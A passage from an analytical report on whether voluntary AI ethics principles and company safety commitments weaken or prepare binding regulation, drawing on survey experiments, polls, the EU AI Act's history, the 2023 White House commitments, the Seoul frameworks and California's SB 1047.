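In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for governing AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety-first proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, but chose government authority only about 3 points more often than self-regulation. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese people preferred government, Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

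A voluntary scheme could therefore be quite popular. If the two effects simply add up, people would choose a safety scheme run by companies more often than an innovation scheme run by government. But no participant read that companies had already made promises, so the experiment can't show whether a promise makes a law seem less necessary.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Two groups read the reassuring news that AI saves energy and helps to cut carbon emissions, two read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, and the fifth read nothing. Participants then rated how likely they were to support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on a scale from −100 to 100.

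The good news raised people's belief that AI would help the environment by about 20 points on a similar scale. Their support for regulation fell by 4 points, from an average of about 42. Brodeur and his colleagues describe this in their abstract as lower support, but the drop was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069), even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. Bad news raised support for regulation by about 5 points (p = 0.027). If companies' promises work in the same way, they might improve people's opinion of AI a good deal without much reducing support for regulation. But a promise to behave well may look more like a replacement for a law than news that a technology saves energy does.

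*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Whether the company was described as having safeguards varied between groups. Participants then rated their support for the project, not for a law, so this experiment too leaves the main question open.

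Laws can also influence how people think about ethics. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to read about different proposed AI regulations. Managers who read about a regulation attached more importance to ethical issues in AI. Ethics codes and laws would then complement each other in a way that the debate about crowding out tends to overlook, because even a proposed law can make people take ethics more seriously.

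### What AI researchers want from themselves and from governments

AI researchers have accepted for years that safety is partly their responsibility. In a survey published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and her colleagues questioned 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Strong majorities wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority and wanted research institutions to check work for possible harms before publication. Most thought their colleagues should not work on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents trusted international and scientific organisations more than technology companies to shape AI in the public interest.

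More recently, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought that catastrophic risks from AI were overstated, so at least a fifth must have thought both that the risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Researchers can feel a professional duty to consider these risks without being alarmed by them, and those who aren't alarmed have less reason to want a law addressing them.

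Surveys of AI experts have generally found broad support for regulation, according to a review of earlier work in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). But *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* found that researchers wanted companies to act and were neutral on average about regulation. On a scale from −2 to 2, they averaged 0.79 on whether developers should adopt safeguards now and −0.09 on whether governments should regulate now. The public averaged 0.81 on regulation.

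Crowding out could explain that pattern, but so could doubts about timing. The questions concerned AI systems with subjective experience, which few researchers thought existed yet. Researchers may have seen a law as premature and a company's precautions as an easy way to prepare. They may not feel the same about laws on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

None of these surveys compares researchers' own commitments, such as signing a pledge or turning down a project, with their support for a particular law. Even if one did, a correlation would not show what the commitment had caused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. Of the worried ones, 60% sign a pledge and 80% support a law. Of the others, 20% sign and 40% support the law. Signing has no effect on anybody's opinion. The pledge then has 300 worried signatories and 100 others, and support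 for the law is:

- among signatories, (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 70%
- among everyone else, (200 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.4) / 600 ≈ 53%

The pledge seems to go with 17 points more support, although it had no effect on support. If signing had lowered signatories' support by 5 points, to 65%, they would still be well ahead of non-signatories. A survey could therefore find that ethically committed researchers support regulation most, even if their commitments were crowding out some of that support.

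### Polls on voluntary and mandatory rules

When pollsters make Americans choose between voluntary and mandatory rules for AI, most choose mandatory ones. The clearest figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The think tank ran the poll itself on 10 and 11 June 2026, with 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
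|---|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |

The 38-point margin for government-led standards is far wider than the 3 points that Lundgren and Tallberg found across seven countries. Part of the difference must come from the question, because the institute asked directly who should lead, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's participants weighed that against the aim of the rules and their international reach. People may hold a clear view about who should be in charge without giving it much weight alongside those other features.

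The wording of the third choice, mandatory standards, probably helped it win. It mentioned preventing AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for any illegal activity. Maitra and her colleagues worry that companies will persuade people to accept roughly the no-regulation view. Only 8% of voters chose that option, so companies would have to change many people's minds.

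Forced-choice questions also treat the two kinds of measure as substitutes. A voter who wants companies to review their models now and Congress to require it later cannot say so. These questions can show how much the popularity of a strict measure depends on the alternative. When the institute offered voters either a ban on local data centres or data centres with no rules on AI, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections, only 38% did. Support for the ban was thus 19 points lower when voters could choose a milder measure, though that measure was also binding.

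Many Americans are also suspicious of the industry's motives. For *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey that the polling company Verasight sponsored itself, it asked 1,690 adults in June about regulations proposed by AI companies. 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% thought the two motives were equal. The rest were unsure. As early as August 2023, weeks after leading AI companies made their first safety commitments at the White House, 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to a survey for the AI Policy Institute reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

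This distrust should limit false hope, since people who don't believe a promise have little reason to stop supporting a law because of it. In the experiments on voluntary environmental programmes, researchers told participants what the firms were doing, whereas an AI company would first have to convince a sceptical public to believe its promises.

People might believe a promise by scientists more readily than one by a company. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first, with 48%, while AI companies got 21%. If promises weaken support for a law by giving people false hope, a code written by respected academics could weaken it more than an equally weak promise from a company. Nobody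 has tested this, and most engineers who would sign such a code work for the companies.

Binding rules also remained popular after the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in August 2025, majorities of both parties favoured a treaty to ban such weapons. The pledge evidently did not make the idea unpopular, though it is unknown whether the treaty would have had even more support without it. Few respondents are likely to have heard of the pledge.

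### Opinion around the White House accord

The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 could have led to crowding out, because the companies agreed to voluntary measures in place of new federal rules. Pollsters at the time asked about other things. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, described in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), found that 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. The university published the result the day after the accord but finished interviewing on 27 September, so the poll measured opinion before the accord.

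MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. A Reuters/Ipsos survey, reported on 7 October in International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. The next day, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

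The 91% and 74% figures come from different questions, so they can't show whether support fell. Measuring a change would require repeating the same question. An agency is a more specific idea than guardrails, and fewer people object to the vaguer idea. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% among the same voters, depending on how the pollsters worded the question.

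Navigator Research, a Democratic-leaning polling project, did repeat a question about AI regulation. The share of Americans who wanted more of it rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in the survey of 1 to 5 October 2026 (Navigator Research, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling*, 2026). Two other questions come closer to isolating the accord's effect because Navigator also asked them in September. Between September and October, the share who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 16% to 21%, the share with a favourable view of AI rose from 42% to 46%, and the share with an unfavourable view fell from 51% to 45%.

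So people grew a little friendlier to AI while becoming more eager for politicians to deal with it. Similarly, in Brodeur's experiment, good news about energy improved opinions of AI without clearly reducing support for regulation. A month after the accord, more than 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio supported AI safety measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*).

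But these polls can't establish that the accord had no effect. Many people had probably not heard of it by 5 October. Security breaches by AI agents, warnings from company leaders and an election campaign were also pushing opinion towards regulation in the autumn of 2026. If those events raised support by ten points and the accord lowered it by four, pollsters would have recorded a rise of six. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 56% of voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved. That suggests the voluntary approach had not persuaded many people, although voters may disapprove of a president for other reasons.

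### The missing experiment

An experiment with random assignment would solve this problem, because all the participants would have lived through the same news. One group would read about a pledge by AI researchers, a second about a commitment by AI companies, a third about both, and a fourth about something unrelated to AI. Everyone would then read the same description of a specific bill and its cost, and say whether legislators should pass it. The bill might, for example, require independent audits of the largest developers. Asking about a specific bill is better than asking about guardrails in general, because almost everybody favours guardrails.

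The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Call support for the bill p₁ in the group that read about something unrelated and p₂ in a group that read about a promise. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If a promise lowers support from 70% to 60%, then n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353, or about 360 with a few to spare.

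| Support without a promise | Support with one | People per group | People in all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 360 | 1,440 |
| 70% | 65% | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| 70% | 67% | 3,800 | 15,200 |

Detecting a 3-point drop in support takes more than ten times as many people as detecting a 10-point drop. An ordinary opinion poll is nearly big enough to detect a 10-point drop, which is roughly what the experiments on environmental programmes found among the public when a whole industry took part. People who had listed their own good deeds for the climate showed a drop closer to 5 points. A 3-point drop would hardly worry a legislator whose bill has 70% support, so the 5-point drop in the middle row seems the most sensible target. Testing whether a pledge and a company commitment together have more effect than the sum of their separate effects would take about twice as many people per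 group for an effect of the same size.

A few additions would make the results more useful. Some participants could read that every leading company had signed the promise and others that only half had, because full participation mattered so much in the environmental experiments. Some could also read about the promise's limits, to test whether admitting them restores support. The study could ask participants how much the promise would reduce the danger, to help identify false hope, and question them again a month later to see whether any effect lasts.

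AI researchers need a different version of the experiment, because for them the main question is what happens after they make a promise themselves. The experimenters could invite a random half to sign a pledge before asking about the bill. They should then compare everyone invited with everyone not invited, rather than signatories with non-signatories, because worried researchers are more likely to sign. The obstacle is finding enough participants. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* drew on 582 researchers. Splitting that many evenly between the two groups would be enough to detect a drop in support of about 11 percentage points from 70%, but probably not a drop of 5. If many of those invited declined to sign, the pledge would need to change signatories' opinions even more for the effect to be detectable.

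## Did AI ethics principles hold off regulation?

Survey experiments measure how promises affect opinions, so they can't show whether promises change laws. In AI, the longest record of evidence on that question begins with the ethical principles that companies, researchers and governments published between about 2016 and 2020. Critics called much of this activity ethics washing, meaning a display of ethical principles to avoid binding rules, and some companies did hope to avoid regulation. But the European Union (EU), which sponsored one of the most criticised sets of principles, passed the AI Act, a binding law, in 2024, and there is little evidence that the principles delayed it for long.

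### The wave of principles

In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practices for the industry. Universities and campaign groups could also join, and members promised to try to uphold its "tenets" on matters such as fairness, safety and privacy.

AI researchers wrote their own list of principles in January 2017 at Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. The 23 Asilomar AI Principles ranged from research funding to the control of very advanced systems, and hundreds of researchers signed them. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) points out that people who worked for companies such as IBM and Google signed only as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed the principles in a resolution without legal force.

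Companies issued many more declarations that year. Google published its principles in June, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon. The principles set out general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and listed things Google would not build, including weapons and any surveillance technology that violated international norms.

Also in June 2018, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI and then recommend policies. The group published a draft in December, received more than 500 comments and issued the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. They set out seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, transparency and accountability, but nobody had to follow them.

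### The charge of ethics washing

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, wrote that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He blamed governments as well as companies, because politicians who could not or would not regulate found ethics an easy way to look active. The European Commission planned to base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law. Wagner asked why it did not simply enforce those rights in digital technology. He called the voluntary principles "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could claim in court and which the Commission might make binding only after enough companies had violated them.

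Wagner did not want to abandon ethics. He proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously:

- The organisation involves outsiders early and regularly.
- Someone independent oversees it.
- It explains how it reached its decisions.
- It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them.
- It does not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights.
- It explains how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when they conflict.

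The last two would address much of the worry about crowding out, because a company would have to admit that its principles did not replace a law.

Rodrigo Ochigame made a broader accusation in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, whose director, Joichi Ito, helped run a $27 million fund for research on AI ethics and governance. The article distinguishes between voluntary principles, moderate laws that require technical adjustments, and restrictive laws that limit or ban a technology. Technology companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. Ochigame argues that by funding research on how to make algorithms fair, the companies steered universities towards adjusting controversial technologies and away from asking whether anyone should use them.

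The main example concerns a California bail law that expanded the use of algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership on AI asked its members to help write a statement to the state's judicial authorities. Ochigame and several colleagues thought courts should not use these tools at all, but the draft treated bias as a technical problem that better data could solve. The final version added that many experts believed nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ito complained privately that the Partnership "water[ed] down" what his group tried to say.

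This shows an industry-funded body softening academic advice, but it is an awkward example of companies forestalling regulation. None of the large companies in the Partnership sold bail algorithms, as Ochigame acknowledges, so they had little of their own to protect. Facial recognition is a better example. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities banned their own agencies from using it, while Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

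### How the red lines disappeared

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, made the charge as a member of the Commission's expert group. *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger 2019), his slides for a meeting at the European Parliament, defines ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. By his count, 23 of the group's 52 experts came from companies and only four were philosophers.

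The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", or things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. *No red lines*, for which Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the group, reports that the two men's list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry representatives pressed the group to remove the term "red lines". Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations, singled out the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group for large technology companies, who declined to comment.

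The prohibitions had already been softened to "critical concerns" by the time AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* in December 2018, and the experts admitted in the draft that they disagreed about them. Yet they also wrote there that governments should never systematically score citizens. Legal Futures reported that in the final guidelines they asked instead for scoring to be transparent and fair and for people to be able to challenge their scores.

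Industry pressure doesn't explain every deletion. The group also reduced a section on long-term risks, such as AI that develops consciousness or its own morality, to a footnote. Two academic ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to resign over that section. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, confirms in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) that opinions on the most controversial subjects often did not split between industry, universities and campaign groups.

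All the members, including Metzinger, signed the guidelines, and none used the right to publish a dissent. In a newspaper article reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. He argued that Europe needed binding and enforceable rules with democratic legitimacy, and that companies were using the debate about ethics to delay them.

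### What 24 companies did with their principles

De Laat examined whether companies acted on their commitments to AI ethics. He found 24 companies that built their own AI and had either published principles or joined the Partnership on AI, then searched for what they had done by early 2021 to put those commitments into practice. He left out Chinese companies and those that published mainly in languages other than English.

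| What de Laat looked for | Companies, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| An ethics committee or similar body | 8 |
| More diverse teams, but no such body | 2 |
| No steps in how the company was run | 14 |
| Training materials, software tools or both | 12 |
| A published position on government regulation | 10 |

So most of the companies had not visibly changed how they made decisions. Only three of the eight with an ethics body also had a panel of outside advisers. Google announced an outside council in 2019 but cancelled it within weeks, after an outcry over one of its members.

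Google, Microsoft and IBM had done much more than the rest to train staff and release free software that checks whether a model treats groups differently, explains its predictions or protects private data. De Laat concludes that the charge of *mere* ethics washing does not apply to them. Ochigame would count the same software as evidence for the charge, because it adjusts a technology without restricting it. Both can be right, because a tool that measures bias helps companies sell facial recognition and regulators enforce rules against bias.

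De Laat relied on what companies chose to publish, so he could not tell whether any company had cancelled a project because of its principles or had done more than it announced. The companies' statements about laws matter more to the question of crowding out.

In his abstract, de Laat counts all ten companies that took a position as supporters of government regulation. His detailed findings suggest nine, because the German software company SAP said in 2018 that AI needed no new laws. SAP openly wanted to forestall such laws, and proposed a global code of conduct that could serve as a "market-driven alternative to AI-specific regulation".

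Most of the others came to support regulation after publishing their principles. In January 2018 Microsoft wanted time to settle the principles before anyone wrote new laws, but six months later it asked Congress to regulate facial recognition. Throughout 2019 Google held that existing laws were enough in most cases, but in early 2020 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that AI needed to be regulated. De Laat attributes these changes mainly to public criticism, especially of facial recognition systems that made more mistakes with women and people who were not white.

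The companies' support for regulation fits Ochigame's prediction that they would back moderate laws. Nearly all of them wanted rules in proportion to risk, and Microsoft and IBM spoke out against bans. Large companies may prefer a mild law to none, because it burdens smaller rivals more. Their support is evidence against the claim that they wanted no law at all, but they may still have wanted to avoid a strict one.

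### From the guidelines to the AI Act

Defenders of the principles argue that they prepared the way for legislation. Smuha calls ethics and law complementary, and notes that the Commission asked the same experts for both guidelines and policy recommendations. In their recommendations, published on 26 June 2019, the experts asked the Commission to consider requiring record-keeping, audits and pre-deployment checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. As the Commission's former coordinator, Smuha had a reason to defend the process, but the documents support her on this point.

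The guidelines then informed the Commission's February 2020 White Paper, a consultation document on possible laws, according to Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The European Parliament (2020) cited them when it asked for binding rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff.

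| Subject | The expert group, 2018–19 | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | A concern; scoring should be fair and open to challenge | Banned if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or counts against people in an unrelated setting |
| Automatic identification | A concern; needs clearly defined conditions | Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions |
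| AI that passes for human | A concern; people should know they are dealing with a machine | Providers must make sure people are told, unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | A concern | Military uses are exempt |
| Human oversight | Voluntary requirement | Compulsory for high-risk systems |
| Traceability | Part of a voluntary requirement | High-risk systems must keep automatic logs |
| Environmental wellbeing | Voluntary requirement | Mostly left to voluntary codes |
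| Long-term risks | A footnote | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks |

Two of Metzinger's four red lines later became legal bans, with conditions and exceptions, and a third became a duty to inform people. The law does not cover the fourth, autonomous weapons. Industry representatives had got the prohibitions removed from an earlier, non-binding document, but they could not keep all of them out of the law, which is enforced with fines.

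The legislators acknowledged drawing on the 2019 guidelines. *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act lists the guidelines' seven principles, and the European Commission's *Recital 7* page reproduces a passage saying that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties of their own, so these passages show where some of the ideas came from, not how much difference they made. The Act's structure, in which companies check a product against legal requirements before selling it, comes from older European product safety laws. Without the guidelines, the Commission could have written a similar law by combining that structure with existing rules on privacy and discrimination.

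There is even a weak link between researchers' own ethics and the law. The expert group based the principles in its draft on a project that had compared earlier declarations, including the Asilomar AI Principles and the Partnership's tenets. But those were only two of its six sources, and most of what they shared was common to nearly every list. For example, all 19 companies with their own principles in de Laat's study mentioned fairness.

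The guidelines confined long-term risks to a footnote, but that did not keep the subject out of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no special rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added these rules, the part of the Act closest to catastrophic AI risk, after ChatGPT and similar systems had made the models hard to ignore. So the guidelines did not provide the vocabulary for those rules.

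### Intention, delay and cause

People who accuse companies of ethics washing often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that companies intended to delay regulation, that regulation came late, and that the principles caused the delay.

There is good evidence that at least some companies intended their ethics principles to hold off regulation. SAP published its reasoning, and Metcalf and his colleagues heard speakers at industry events describe ethics as a way to fend off government rules. But motives differed, even within one organisation. When Ito met Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind and co-chair of the Partnership, they agreed that the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though they maintained that they had begun with better intentions.

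Whether regulation came late depends on what it is compared with. The clearest delay was in the expert group. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for its ethics guidelines. Debate about ethics thus directly displaced debate about law, much as the attention argument for crowding out would predict. But the group still delivered its policy recommendations by the Commission's deadline of June 2019, so the interruption may have made them less thorough rather than much later.

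A longer delay followed. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office. She took office in December 2019, but the Commission published only the White Paper in that time and did not propose a law until April 2021, more than a year late. Parliament and the member states then took just over three years to adopt the Act, compared with more than four for the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law.

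The principles are hard to blame for that missing year. The Commission was consulting the public on a complicated law during a pandemic, and the expert group had already finished its guidelines and asked the Commission to consider binding rules. Some of the experts thought the White Paper had come too early. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* describes many of them as disappointed that it was "too vague, too soon".

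De Laat goes further and concludes that the principles neither softened nor delayed AI regulation. His main reason is that pressure from society kept growing and large companies accepted the need for rules from mid-2018. This shows that demand for laws continued despite the principles, but not how strong it would have been without them. The EU also had not yet adopted a general AI law when he wrote.

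Comparing Europe with the United States gives a little evidence that company principles were not enough to stop a law. Google, Microsoft and IBM published the same principles for both audiences, and Europe still passed the AI Act. Congress has passed no comparable law and did not act on the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that would have made large companies check their automated systems for bias. By 2020 all the largest Western technology companies had adopted principles, and in the Stanford experiments support for regulation fell most when a whole industry took part.

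But the principles might have mattered more in Washington, where many legislators were already reluctant to regulate. Ochigame's evidence is mainly about companies and universities, not about why members of Congress didn't regulate AI.

The charge may have improved the guidelines. After people complained that the draft blurred the difference between ethics and law, the expert group appointed a small team of lawyers to review the text. The final version separates legal duties from ethical ones and repeats that the guidelines "do not intend to substitute any form of current or future policymaking". That comes close to meeting one of Wagner's conditions. Critics can also go too far. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, criticizes both companies' shallow use of ethics and the habit of dismissing ethics altogether because companies have misused it.

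### Withdrawing a promise and postponing a law

The AI Act's first bans, including the one on social scoring, began to apply on 2 February 2025. Two days later Google published new AI principles that dropped its list of things it would not build, including its promises about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles kept a general commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

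Laws can be delayed too. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and most of its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Companies had lobbied for more time, but neither they nor the Commission had to argue that voluntary principles made the rules unnecessary.

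The Commission also needed Parliament and the member states to agree to the new timetable, whereas Google could act alone. But the Act exempts military uses, so it gave no protection on weapons when Google dropped its promise. Some of Google's employees had won that promise, on a subject European legislators later left out, and it lasted less than seven years.

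## Have AI companies' commitments since 2023 delayed law or prepared it?

AI companies' promises since 2023 have been more specific than their earlier principles, and American states have turned several of them into legal duties. Congress has not done so, but the promises seem to have had little to do with that. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House and a senator blocked an AI safety bill. This is the episode that looks most like crowding out, but the bill had almost no chance of becoming law that autumn even without the accord.

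### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Each company made eight promises:

- Test models before release, with some help from outside experts.
- Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
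- Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model.
- Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.
- Develop ways to tell users when AI made a sound or an image.
- Publish reports on what models can and cannot do.
- Give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy.
- Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

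The companies intended to keep these promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so as written they were an interim measure before law. The White House described them similarly in a September 2023 fact sheet, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, which said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action" and working with companies in the meantime.

A binding rule soon followed. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. This sequence fits the complement view, but officials were already preparing the order when they announced the promises, so the promises may not have caused it.

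A president can revoke an executive order almost as easily as a company can withdraw a promise. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that set up a pre-release government review of the most capable models but let developers decline it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a full circle. In less than three years the United States had gone from promises to a duty and back to voluntary measures, mainly because it had changed presidents.

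### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54% (16 × 17 / 5).

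A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since security teams have good reasons to keep their methods quiet and Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what a company had made public. They also found some commitments too vague to grade easily, and others hard to apply to companies that build on other companies' models. But legislators face the same difficulty when they try to judge whether promises have made a law unnecessary, and a promise that nobody can check gives them little reason to wait.

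The scores also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have published its test results anyway, and there was no similar group of companies without commitments to compare against. Unlike the researchers who studied Responsible Care, Wang and colleagues had no legally required data. They mainly recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that outsiders can verify.

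### Seoul and the safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu, made more demanding promises. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A threshold might be the point at which a model could give someone real help in building a biological weapon. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

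Four more companies signed later. By March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks, which leaves eight of the 20 signatories without one. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft and did not replace it until August.

Some companies that did publish frameworks later loosened them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance. It promised regular public reports on risk instead, arguing that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on.

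Companies also disagreed with outsiders about what they had promised. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and no court or regulator could settle the dispute.

OpenAI's clause makes its promise depend on how its rivals behave, much like the pledges that Han and colleagues modelled. Those pledges also carried penalties for cheating, which the Seoul commitments lack. OpenAI made its change three months after Trump revoked Biden's order, which fits the economists' prediction that companies drop promises when a law becomes less likely. But companies usually gave competition as their reason, and it had been growing for years.

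### The defeat of SB 1047

California came close to enacting a much stronger law in 2024. Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Newsom vetoed it a month later.

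Voluntary promises do not seem to have defeated the bill, since its opponents mostly did not argue that those promises made it unnecessary. OpenAI wanted the federal government, not the states, to regulate frontier safety. Meta warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone could download and adapt. Eight California Democrats in Congress thought the science of testing AI was too immature. Newsom did not mention the companies' promises in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security".

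Voluntary testing did come into the debate, however. On 29 August 2024, as the bill was clearing the legislature, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, test their new models before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement and said it was important for this to happen at the national level. Since OpenAI opposed the state bill, he was in effect recommending voluntary federal testing instead. Newsom also referred to guidance that the institute was preparing. But Anthropic signed its agreement eight days after telling Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so a company could volunteer for testing without opposing the bill.

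The bill's supporters made more use of the promises than its opponents did. Wiener argued that he was asking large companies to do only what they had already committed to. After the veto, he complained that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public. A company that has promised to test its models can't easily claim that testing is impossible, but it can still object to penalties. Before it came to favor the bill, Anthropic asked legislators to limit the state's power to act in advance of any harm, and they largely did.

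### From company practice to state law

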